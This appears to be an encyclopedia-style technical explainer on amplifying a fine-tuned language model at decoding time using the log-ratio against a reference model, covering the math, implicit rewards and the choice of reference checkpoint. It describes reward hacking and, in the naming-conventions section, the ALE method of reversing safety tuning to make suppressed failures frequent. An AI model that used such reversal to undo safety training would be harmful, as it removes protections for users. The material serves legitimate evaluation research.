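# Amplifying a fine-tuned language model's behaviour at inference

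## What it means to amplify a tuned model

Amplification is a way of generating text from a fine-tuned language model that strengthens the effects of its fine-tuning. It requires the tuned model, taken after the training stage of interest, and a reference model, usually the checkpoint from which that stage began. Before each new word, software compares the two models' predictions, takes the difference as the effect of the training, and shifts the tuned model's prediction further in the same direction. Neither model's parameters change. Researchers have used the technique to get responses people prefer from chat models and more correct answers from reasoning models. They have also used it to expose faults that a tuned model shows too rarely for ordinary testing to find.

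### From logits to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities: it raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. For a token *v* with logit $h_v$,

$$p(v)=\frac{e^{h_v}}{\sum_u e^{h_u}}.$$

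The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time, while sampling draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their log-probabilities. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels in the division. A log-probability is a logit minus such a constant, so the formulas below give the same result with either.

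### What fine-tuning changes

A model that has only been pretrained does little except continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that, given a question about the capital of France, continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

Developers usually try supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. They collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce those responses, which mostly teaches it the question-and-answer format.

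Preference tuning starts with an annotator, human or machine, who compares two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these marks to train a reward model, a network that gives any response a single score. The gap between two scores predicts which response an annotator would prefer. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts probability towards the responses that score well. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the pairs themselves, without a separate reward model or generation loop. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one,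 measuring both against the reference model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. *Tulu 3* (2024) named the method. It keeps the objective of RLHF but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Much of the skill of current reasoning models comes from RLVR.

Developers often run the three in sequence. According to Lambert, the Tülu 3 recipe used about a million examples for SFT, then about a million preference pairs, then about ten thousand prompts for RLVR. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that the open model family OLMo 2 went through the same stages in the same order. Each stage produces a checkpoint, so one released model can have several candidate reference models.

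Preference tuning also comes with a restraint. A reward model only approximates what people want, and a language model that trains hard against it will find responses that score well and read badly, which researchers call reward hacking. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, describe a bare case: a summariser whose only reward is for writing 40 to 50 tokens could earn all of it by copying the source text and cutting it off in that range. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the model in training from the reference model. For two next-token distributions *P* and *Q*,

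$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_v P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}.$$

The value is zero when the distributions agree and grows as *P* puts weight on tokens that are improbable under *Q*. It is not a true distance, because swapping *P* and *Q* can change the result. A smaller β lets the tuned model move further from the reference model to increase reward.

### The rule

The log-ratio of a token is its log-probability under the tuned model minus its log-probability under the reference model. A positive log-ratio means that training made the token likelier at that point in the text. Amplification adds a multiple of the log-ratio to the tuned model's own score. Huang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning*, write the rule in the form

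$$\log p_\gamma(v)=\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v)+\gamma\,\big[\log p_{\text{tuned}}(v)-\log p_{\text{ref}}(v)\big]-\log Z,$$

where log *Z* is whatever constant makes the new probabilities sum to one, and γ is the strength.

Suppose a user asks "Can I stop my antibiotics early?" and the reply can begin with only two tokens, "No" and "Yes". The reference model gives "No" a probability of 0.10. Preference tuning moves this in the right direction, to 0.25, but greedy decoding still answers "Yes". With γ = 1, the rule squares each tuned probability, divides the result by the reference probability, and renormalises. This gives 0.25² / 0.10 = 0.625 for "No" and 0.75² / 0.90 = 0.625 for "Yes", so each token ends up with a probability of 0.50. With γ = 2, "No" reaches 0.75. Tuning triples the odds of "No" from 1:9 to 1:3, and each unit of γ triples them again.

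Setting γ = −1 gives back the reference model, and γ = −0.5 puts "No" at 0.16, between the two models' probabilities. Values from −1 to 0 therefore blend the models, while values above 0 move the distribution beyond both, on the tuned model's side. Amplification works the same way whether or not the change was a good one. If tuning had tripled the odds of "Yes", amplification would have tripled them again.

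Liu and colleagues tested Zephyr-7B, an open chat model, with a request for help making a fake credit card. The reference model gave instructions, while the tuned model advised against it and warned of the legal consequences. At γ = 9 the reply still included the warning, but its words were starting to run together and it was losing coherence.

The same γ can have a much larger effect on one pair of models than on another, because one training run may shift the logits far more than another. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) therefore prefer the KL divergence as a common scale in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*. In the antibiotics example, the tuned model's divergence from the reference model is 0.09, and amplifying with γ = 1 raises it to 0.51.

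### One rule, many letters

Several research communities arrived at this arithmetic independently, as *Reading the Finetuning Prior* (Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues, 2026) points out, but they use conflicting symbols. That paper's method, contrastive decoding diffing, recovers facts planted in a model by fine-tuning. The paper writes the strength as β, which RLHF uses for its penalty. Aranguri and McGrath (2025) use α in the method they later called logit diff amplification, described in *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. ExPO, the method in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also uses α, but to multiply a difference between parameters.

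| Method | What it computes | Strength γ |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding-time realignment | λ · tuned + (1 − λ) · reference | λ − 1 |
| Logit diff amplification | tuned + α · (tuned − reference) | α |
| Contrastive decoding diffing | (1 + β) · tuned − β · reference | β |
| ExPO | the same sum as logit diff amplification, taken over parameters | α, but on weights |
| ALE | reference + α · (reference − tuned) | −1 − α |

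The ALE row is the most likely to mislead, because its α measures steps from the reference model away from the tuned model. A value of −1 gives the tuned model, 0 gives the reference model, and positive values go past the reference model to reverse the tuning. Reichherzer and colleagues study failures that safety training has suppressed, and reversing the training makes those failures frequent enough to count. The ExPO row also needs care, because multiplying a weight difference and a log-ratio by the same factor does not generally give the same output, since a network's logits are not a linear function of its parameters.

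*Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer et al., 2025) presents a method with no strength setting. It shortlists tokens that are plausible under the tuned model and picks the one with the highest log-ratio. Greedy decoding with the rule above, over the same shortlist, approaches that choice as γ goes to infinity.

### Why amplify instead of training further

The KL penalty is one reason a tuned model can be undertrained. It protects against reward hacking, but it also stops training short of what the preference data would support. Berdoz and colleagues argue that the tuned model keeps the reference model's biases even if the reward is exactly right, so it can still rank a worse response first when the reference model strongly favours that response. The antibiotics example illustrates this. Zheng and colleagues add a second cause of undertraining, which is that the model receives the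 reward only as labels or scores on sampled text, a sparse and noisy signal. They also warn that amplification will strengthen any spurious habits the model picked up in training, such as a bias toward long answers, along with the intended behaviour.

Training the model further is an alternative, but it takes more data and computing. Good preference data are expensive and hard to get, and Berdoz and colleagues simulate that scarcity by tuning on only a tenth of each training set. Developers also can't tell in advance which β is best, so they train several models and compare them. With amplification, they can instead change one number, γ, at generation time. Liu and colleagues show that this approximates a model trained with the penalty divided by 1 + γ, so γ = 1 approximates training with half the original β. In their summarisation experiment, some weaker penalties worked better than the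 one used in training, and retraining models with those penalties confirmed this.

The argument from the KL penalty is weaker for reasoning models. DAPO, a widely used RLVR algorithm and the baseline Huang and colleagues use, drops the KL term. If amplification helps a model trained without a KL penalty, the reason can't be that the penalty was set too high.

### What access it takes

At each step, both models must receive exactly the same text, and the software needs the full next-token distribution from each. The models must also share a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, because the subtraction matches their vocabularies entry by entry. The output rule does not require access to the weights. Brzozowski and colleagues use only the logits, an approach they call grey-box access.

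Developers meet these conditions for their own models, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model together with its predecessor. The predecessor is often unavailable, however. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues found that LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3, Gemma and Qwen had been released without their SFT checkpoints, so they tested twelve models whose developers had published both the SFT checkpoint and the final version. A pretrained base model is easier to find and can stand in for the SFT checkpoint, but the subtraction then amplifies the effects of SFT as well as those of preference tuning. Customers of a closed model who receive only text cannot apply the rule.

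### Measures of success

For open-ended chat, the easiest measure to use is the average score from a reward model. The scale is arbitrary, so score differences are meaningful only for the same dataset and reward model. In the experiments of Berdoz and colleagues, DPO-tuned versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model average 0.98 under the reward model for one dataset and 13.64 under the reward model for another. A score is also weak evidence if the reward model was involved in the tuning. Zheng and colleagues guarded against this by choosing a reward model that nobody had used to train or label data for the models under test.

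A pairwise win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one system's response to another's. The judge may be a reward model, a language model or a person, and 50% means the two systems are tied. How good a win rate is depends on the opponent. Beating one's own tuned model 55% of the time is a modest gain, while 25% against a much stronger model can be a good result.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of AlpacaEval that compares every system with the same opponent, GPT-4 Turbo. The tested system and GPT-4 Turbo answer the same 805 instructions, a GPT-4 Turbo judge gives the probability that it prefers the tested system's answer, and the average is the win rate. The judge strongly favours longer answers. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its own normal answers ranged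 from 22.9% to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model's identity, the difference in length and the instruction's difficulty. They then set the length term to zero to estimate the win rate at equal length. This narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6% and raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

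Length-controlled scores can still be manipulated. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that a single model's length-controlled score varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested. Amplification can lengthen answers if tuning did, so a gain of a few points on the plain win rate may be mostly due to length.

Mathematics and programming allow a direct check. Avg@k is the share of correct answers among *k* sampled attempts at each problem, averaged over problems. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. The standard estimator comes from Chen and colleagues, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021): generate *n* attempts, at least as many as *k*, count the *c* correct ones, and compute

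$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k},$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts picked from the *n* are all wrong. With 2 correct answers out of 32, avg@32 is about 6% and pass@16 about 76%. Plugging the 6% into the simpler formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* would give 64%, an instance of the underestimate that Chen and colleagues warn of. The estimate also assumes that the attempts are independent draws from the model on the same prompt, as *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) stresses.

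Avg@k and pass@k can move in opposite directions. A method that makes a model give its most common answer more often raises avg@k on problems where that answer is right, but lowers pass@k on problems where the model gave the right answer only rarely.

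## Reading the difference between two models as a reward

The best-developed argument for amplification starts from the KL penalty. If training with that penalty reaches its exact optimum, the log-ratio equals the reward up to a scale and a constant, and amplification has the same effect as retraining with a smaller penalty. Liu and colleagues prove this for whole responses. But decoders work one token at a time and real models only approximate the optimum, so experiments are needed to find out how well the result holds in practice.

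### The optimum of penalised training

Fix a prompt, and write *r(y)* for the reward of a response *y*. Training with a KL penalty looks for the distribution *p* over responses that maximises

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

The left-hand sum is the average reward and the right-hand sum is the KL divergence from the reference model. Both are averages over *p*, so they combine into one:

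$$-\beta\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator inside the logarithm would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. Dividing it by its sum *Z* makes it one:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The objective equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of *p* from *p\**. The first term does not depend on *p*. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when *p* equals *p\**, so *p\** alone maximizes the objective. The probability of each response under *p\** is its probability under the reference model multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Two responses with equal rewards therefore have the same relative odds as they do under the reference model.

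Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward back:

$$r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z.$$

*Z* is a sum over every possible response, so it is infeasible to compute, but it is the same for all responses to one prompt and cancels when two of them are compared. The difference between their rewards is therefore β times the difference between their log-ratios, so researchers call the log-ratio an implicit reward. DPO relies on the same identity. Its loss is a reward model's loss with β times the log-ratio in place of the score. In the antibiotics example, tuning tripled the odds of "No". If that model were at the optimum with β = 0.1, the reward for "No" would be 0.1 × ln 3, or about 0.11, higher than the reward for "Yes".

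Only differences in log-ratio between responses are meaningful. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q* that the average log-ratio over text sampled from the reference model is minus a KL divergence, so it is negative for every tuned model that differs from its reference. Developers often run SFT on the preferred responses before DPO. In that case, DPO should lower the log-probability of those responses on average, so a negative log-ratio on a good response does not mean that training failed.

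### Amplification as a weaker penalty

Suppose the developer had trained with the penalty β/λ instead of β. The optimum would be proportional to the reference probability times $e^{\lambda r(y)/\beta}$, which is the old factor raised to the power λ. The old factor equals *Z* times the ratio of *p\** to the reference probability. Substituting this, and letting the constant disappear into the normalisation, gives

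$$p^*_{\beta/\lambda}(y)\;\propto\;p_{\text{ref}}(y)\left[\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]^{\lambda}=\;p^*(y)\left[\frac{p^*(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]^{\gamma},\qquad \lambda=1+\gamma.$$

The right-hand side is the amplification rule applied to whole responses, and it does not contain the reward. Someone who has the two models therefore does not need the reward model to get the distribution that a weaker penalty would have produced. Liu and colleagues extend the result to several rewards. If developers have tuned one model for each reward, all from the same reference model, adding the log-ratios with separate weights gives the optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards.

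### Why the optimum can favour the worse response

A developer who has chosen β with care might see no reason to weaken it afterwards. Berdoz and colleagues find one in the biases that a tuned model keeps from its reference model, and the closed form shows how large these can be. For two responses to the same prompt, it gives

$$\log\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}.$$

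Suppose the reward for *y*₁ is 0.3 higher than the reward for *y*₂, and β = 0.1. The last term is then 3, which multiplies the odds of *y*₁ by about 20. If the reference model made *y*₂ 50 times as likely as *y*₁, the tuned model still makes *y*₂ about 2.5 times as likely. Reward hacking does not cause this, because the reward contains no error to exploit.

Amplification multiplies the reward term by λ and leaves the reference term unchanged. With λ = 2, the reward term is 6, and the better response becomes eight times as likely as the worse one. The better response becomes the more likely of the two once λ exceeds 1.3.

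Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, start from the same inequality and examine how it affects training. They define a set of undesirable solutions, which are models that have moved towards the preferred response, compared with the reference model, but still give the rejected one more probability. DPO's loss falls as a model moves into this set, and its gradient shrinks as the model gets further from the reference, so training can stall in this set. They address this by adding constraints to the training objective.

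They also conclude that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if the reference model is not too biased against the preferred responses. This conclusion is stronger than the inequality supports. Reward differences equal log-ratio differences for any reference model, so under the Bradley–Terry model both methods still have the same optimum, which in these cases ranks the pair incorrectly. The stalled models are a favourable case for amplification because their log-ratios already have the right sign, so a large enough γ corrects their ranking.

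The inherited-bias argument is weaker than it looks for long responses. It compares the probabilities of two particular texts, and any particular long text is improbable. A reference model may assign a one-line answer a million times the probability of a given three-paragraph answer because there are so many ways to write three paragraphs. Whether a sampled answer is good or bad depends on the total probability of all the good answers relative to all the bad ones.

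Much of what is inherited from the reference model is also desirable, including its preference for grammatical, sensible text. Berdoz and colleagues report that choosing tokens by the log-ratio alone typically gives degenerate text. A token that the grammar requires is likely under both models, so its log-ratio is close to zero and tokens with higher log-ratios are chosen instead.

### From whole responses to single tokens

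Applying the exact formula requires normalising over all possible responses, which is infeasible. Decoders instead apply the same formula to the next token at each step and normalise over the vocabulary. A small example shows the error this introduces.

A text begins with *a* or *b*, and both models give each a probability of 0.5. If it begins with *b*, it ends there. After *a* comes *c* or *d*. The reference model gives *c* and *d* a probability of 0.5 each, and the tuned model gives *c* 0.9 and *d* 0.1.

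| Response | Reference | Tuned | Exact, λ = 2 | Per token, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a c* | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| *a d* | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| *b* | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

The exact calculation squares each tuned probability and divides it by the reference probability, which gives 0.81, 0.01 and 0.50. These sum to 1.32, so the share of texts that begin with *a* is 0.82/1.32, or about 0.62. The per-token rule leaves *a* at 0.50 because both models give the first token the same probabilities. The rule is correct at the second token, where both methods raise *c* from 0.90 to 0.99.

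The per-token rule goes wrong when it normalises. After *a*, the unnormalised weights of *c* and *d* are 1.62 and 0.02. The rule divides them by their sum, 1.64, and discards the sum. The exact formula keeps it as extra weight for *a*, and 1.64/(1.64 + 1) is again 0.62. For any λ above 1, the discarded sum is greater than one wherever the models disagree about the next token. The per-token rule therefore gives too little weight to openings after which tuning changed the model's predictions a lot, and too much to openings after which the two models agree. The error grows with λ. The exact probability of *a* is 0.90 at λ = 5 and 0.99 at λ = 10, while the per-token rule stays at 0.50. When λ is between 0 and 1, the rule only blends the models and the error is small. At λ = 0.5, the exact probability is 0.47, compared with 0.50 under the per-token rule.

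The same error occurs in power sampling, which raises one model's probabilities for whole responses to a power α to favour its likelier texts. A substitute that takes less compute raises each token's probability to that power, which amounts to amplifying against a reference model that gives every token the same probability. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods agree only if the product of the discarded sums is the same for every response. Karan and Du (2025) write in *Reasoning with Sampling* that, in practice, the per-token version favours tokens with many mediocre continuations over tokens with a few very probable ones. According to *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), the exact probability of a token is its per-token probability times a factor that accounts for the completions still to come and disappears at the last token.

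Sequential Monte Carlo can correct the error. The software writes many partial responses in parallel, weights each one by the sums that the per-token rule discards, and periodically copies the heavily weighted ones and drops the others. In the example, 1,000 partial responses split evenly between *a* and *b*, and weights of 1.64 and 1 bring the share of *a* to the correct 62%. *Power-SMC* (2026) applies such weights to power sampling. *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applies them to distributions that combine several models, which is closer to amplification. Its estimates approach the exact distribution as the number of partial responses grows, but are biased for any finite number. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) finds that the approximate samplers proposed so far, including these, miss the power distribution with realistic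 amounts of compute, so the per-token rule has no exact replacement that takes little compute.

Liu and colleagues measured how far the per-token rule departs from retraining. Using pairs of summaries that people had ranked, they checked how often a model gave the preferred summary the higher average log-probability per token. Amplified and retrained models scored almost the same at low λ but diverged as λ rose, which they attribute to the approximation failing beyond λ = 1. But when a judge model compared summaries written by the two kinds of model, it rated them similarly even at high λ. An amplified model's probabilities can apparently be well off while its text is still about as good. The retrained models are also not exact optima, so the gap in probabilities reflects both the per-token error and imperfect training.

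### What one token's log-ratio measures

Rafailov and colleagues treat each token as a step in a decision problem. The state *s* is the prompt plus the text so far, and choosing a token *v* leads to a new state *s′*. Reward can arrive at any step, though in preference tuning it normally arrives at the end. The value of a state is

$$V(s)=\beta\log\sum_{y}p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid s)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

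where *y* now runs over the ways to complete the text and *r(y)* is the reward still to come. When β is very large, the value is the average reward of the reference model's completions. As β shrinks, it moves towards the reward of the best one. Summing the closed-form optimum over all responses that continue *s* with *v* gives

$$\beta\log\frac{p^*(v\mid s)}{p_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s)}=r(s,v)+V(s')-V(s).$$

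In reinforcement learning, the right-hand side is called an advantage, which is the amount by which choosing *v* improves on the prospects before the choice. Berdoz and colleagues use this equation to justify their decoder.

The log-ratio of a token thus contains two value terms in addition to the token's reward. *V(s)* is the same for every candidate and does not affect the choice. *V(s′)* differs between candidates, which is mostly useful because an opening word with no reward of its own can still have a high log-ratio if good answers tend to follow it.

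Values, however, depend on β. In the example with *a* and *b*, when β = 1, the log-ratios imply rewards of 0.59 for *a c*, −1.61 for *a d* and 0 for *b*. The value after *a* is 0, the same as for *b*, so the first token has a log-ratio of zero. With half the penalty, the value after *a* rises to 0.25, because a less constrained model would almost always pick *c* next. A weaker penalty therefore requires new values, but per-token amplification only multiplies the old ones by λ.

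The mismatch can even make amplification lower the probability of a token that exact amplification would raise. Suppose the tuned model gave *a* a probability of 0.48 and *b* 0.52, with everything else unchanged. Exact amplification with λ = 2 raises *a* to 0.58, while the per-token rule lowers it to 0.46. A decoder that picks the highest log-ratio chooses *b*, whose implicit reward is 0.04, and never reaches *a c*, whose implicit reward is 0.55. Over a complete response the intermediate values cancel, and β times the summed log-ratios equals the total reward minus the value of the prompt. But a decoder that picks one token at a time has to choose before that sum is available. Berdoz and colleagues say that exact maximisation is intractable and use greedy choice as an approximation, so the advantage equation motivates their method but doesn't guarantee its result.

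Annotators label only whole responses, so a trained model might not have useful log-ratios for single tokens. Rafailov and colleagues examined this in Pythia 2.8B, a small open model that they tuned with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. One post described a job offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. They altered a correct summary of it to say that the job was a management position with a salary of $250,000. The log-ratios changed mainly at the tokens with the two errors. They observed this in a few examples and call for larger studies.

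They also tried beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial texts at each step and extends them all. By the equation above, the tuned model's most probable response is also the one with the highest reward after the penalty. Searching with five beams improved win rates by 10–15% over a single beam on 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge. With more beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became very long, because the wider search turned up responses that the implicit reward overrated.

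### Whether tuned models are near the optimum

The proof assumes that the tuned model equals *p\**, but no training run guarantees this. That optimum is the best of all possible distributions, while training has a limited number of samples and can reach only distributions that the network can express. If a run stops early, the log-ratio depends partly on what the model happened to learn first.

Developers could check the closed form's prediction for a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Every correct response to a prompt should have the same log-ratio, which should be 1/β higher than that of every wrong response. If log-ratios vary widely among the correct responses, the model is not at the optimum.

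Liu and colleagues found that amplified models agreed with retrained ones after both reinforcement learning and DPO. This is indirect evidence that the models they started from were not far from optimal, since the agreement would otherwise be surprising. Berdoz and colleagues had mixed results on models tuned with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and limit their main claim to models trained with SFT and then DPO. They attribute this to PPO optimising the model directly against an external reward model and not preserving the gap between the two checkpoints that their decoder uses. In theory the algorithm should make no difference, because PPO and DPO have the same optimum for the same reward and β. If the choice of algorithm decides whether amplification works, at least some of these models must be far from that optimum.

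DPO can also overshoot. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Fisch and colleagues, in which DPO's implicit rewards grow towards infinity and even the preferred responses end up with almost no probability. A preference dataset usually has one label for each pair of responses, and widening the gap between the two log-ratios always lowers the loss on that pair, so the gap keeps growing until training ends. The resulting model behaves as if its β were much smaller than the one its developer set, and amplifying it exaggerates differences that are already too large. β/λ is therefore a rough guide to the effect of a given strength, and developers can't determine the best γ from the β used in training.

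### Supervised fine-tuning, and training without a penalty

The algebra also applies to SFT, even though SFT has no reward and no KL penalty. In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) explain why. If the reward is the log-ratio of the fine-tuned model's probability to the reference model's, and β = 1, the closed form multiplies the reference probability by the ratio of the two probabilities and returns the fine-tuned model exactly. Every fine-tuned model is therefore the exact solution to some penalised reward problem, and amplifying it solves the same problem with a weaker penalty. Chijiwa and colleagues also show that each model corresponds to one reward, apart from a constant for each prompt.

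The result is circular as a justification, since it defines the reward as whatever training changed. Chijiwa and colleagues make the definition more informative by examining the usual training loss. Minimising that loss raises the reward of the demonstrated answer relative to the average reward of the pretrained model's answers. The implicit reward of an SFT model therefore measures how much a response resembles the demonstrations rather than the pretrained model's usual output.

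More of that resemblance is not always better. The SFT loss is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of the demonstrations, so a fully trained SFT model already matches them at γ = 0. Suppose 30% of the demonstrations open with "Certainly", compared with 10% of the reference model's responses. A perfect SFT model would also open with it 30% of the time, and amplifying with γ = 1 would raise this to 62%. The argument that a penalty held training back does not apply to SFT, but amplification could still help a model that has not finished learning, or one whose demonstrations show a desirable quality only faintly.

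When reinforcement learning has no KL penalty (β = 0), there is no penalty for λ to divide. The best distribution then puts all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, and the reference model has no influence. Real runs stop long before that point, and the log-ratio then reflects which responses training happened to sample and reinforce. Chijiwa and colleagues' identity still supplies an implicit reward, but that reward need not agree with the program that checked the answers. For reasoning models, Huang and colleagues base the case for amplification on how policy-gradient updates shift probabilities.

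### How good the implicit reward is

Any two models with a common vocabulary define an implicit reward, so having one doesn't show that it is any good. Rafailov and colleagues note that the reward for which a given language model is optimal may not be smooth or well behaved. The usual test is to count how often the preferred response gets the higher score in pairs the model has not trained on, where guessing would be right half the time.

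Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, ran this test against ordinary reward models. They trained each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, in two ways, using the same preference pairs and Bradley–Terry loss. One version computed the score with an added output layer, as a conventional reward model does. The other used β times the log-ratio, which makes its training identical to DPO. They trained separately on UltraFeedback, which contains general chat preferences, and RewardMATH, which contains mathematics solutions.

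| Training data | Test data | Conventional reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | A different mathematics set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

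The implicit reward carries information about quality, but on ordinary chat it is clearly less accurate than a conventional reward model trained on the same data. The gap is widest when the wording changes but the subject stays the same, and it closes or reverses when the subject changes. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) found a smaller deficit for DPO's implicit reward, averaging 3% and at most 7% across five settings that differed from the training data.

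Razin and colleagues isolated the effect of wording in a simpler experiment. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and the preferred responses agreed while the rejected ones disagreed. Both kinds of reward ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the conventional reward was still perfect, but the implicit reward was right only 2% of the time, far below chance. They explain this reversal by analysing the training updates. A conventional reward model scores a response from the network's internal representation, which is similar for sentences with similar meanings. The implicit reward is calculated from token probabilities. Words that fit the same place in a sentence share a fixed total probability, so training that makes one way of agreeing more likely can make others less likely.

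Amplifying such a model would make it favour the phrases it saw in training even more strongly over equally good alternatives. But the accuracy figures may overstate the harm, because they come from text that other people or models wrote. An amplified decoder scores continuations of its own text, most of which already have a high probability under the tuned model.

High accuracy does not guarantee useful amplification either. Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-1B to distinguish correct from incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly, slightly more than a conventional reward model did, yet the model trained this way never generated a correct cycle. They prove that a model can rank perfectly even if its probability of producing a correct response is at most a constant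 factor higher than the reference model's. If a correct route starts out a billion times less likely than a wrong one and its log-ratio is 3 higher, even exact amplification needs λ of about 7 to make the correct route more likely.

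## Choosing which model to subtract

The implicit reward comes from two models, and someone who has settled on the tuned model still has to choose the other. The log-ratio contains every difference between them, and amplification multiplies all of it, wanted or not. The methods in this section share one form, in which they start from one model's scores and add the difference between two others:

$$\text{score}(v)=\log p_{\text{start}}(v)+\gamma\,\big[\log p_{+}(v)-\log p_{-}(v)\big].$$

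In amplification, the tuned model fills both of the first two places and the reference model fills the third.

### The previous checkpoint or the pretrained model

The checkpoint from which a training stage began differs from the tuned model by that stage alone. The pretrained model differs from it by all the stages since. For a model that went through SFT and then preference tuning, the wider contrast splits into two:

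$$\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{pre}}(v)}=\log\frac{p_{\text{tuned}}(v)}{p_{\text{SFT}}(v)}+\log\frac{p_{\text{SFT}}(v)}{p_{\text{pre}}(v)}.$$

The first term is the effect of preference tuning and the second is the effect of SFT. Subtracting the pretrained model applies the same γ to both, so it can also amplify unwanted behaviour from SFT. Suppose a user asks "Which planet has the most moons?" and the model can begin its answer with "Saturn", which is right, with "Jupiter", or with "Great", as in "Great question!". Suppose also that SFT taught the model to open with pleasantries and preference tuning taught it to prefer the accurate answer.

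| First word | Pretrained | After SFT | Tuned | γ = 1, SFT model subtracted | γ = 1, pretrained model subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.97 |
| Jupiter | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Saturn | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.02 |

With the SFT checkpoint as reference, "Saturn" becomes the most likely opening. With the pretrained model as reference, the pleasantry takes 97% of the probability, although preference tuning had made it less common. No choice of γ fixes this, because "Saturn" is slightly less likely under the tuned model than under the pretrained one, so every positive γ pushes it down. Someone who has all three models can give the two terms separate strengths and set the second to zero.

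*Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested such a wide contrast with Llama 2. It took the log-ratio between the 7-billion-parameter chat model and its pretrained version and added it to the pretrained 13B model. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, the words whose probability rose most included "Here", "Additionally", "There" (as in "There is no scientific") and "provide" (as in "I cannot provide"). On arithmetic word problems, the log-ratio raised the probability of the chosen token by 0.131 on the left of an equals sign, where the model sets up a calculation, and by 0.056 on the right, where only one result is correct. This contrast therefore contains a good deal of style, caution and method, and less factual knowledge.

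They also multiplied the log-ratio by values from 0.2 to 2.0. The share of truthful answers kept rising, but the share of informative answers peaked at a multiplier of 0.4. They suggest that applying too much of the tuning makes the model decline to answer. A user who raised the multiplier on this contrast to get more truthful answers would also get more refusals.

The choice disappears for models that go straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, because the pretrained model is then also the previous checkpoint.

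### A smaller model

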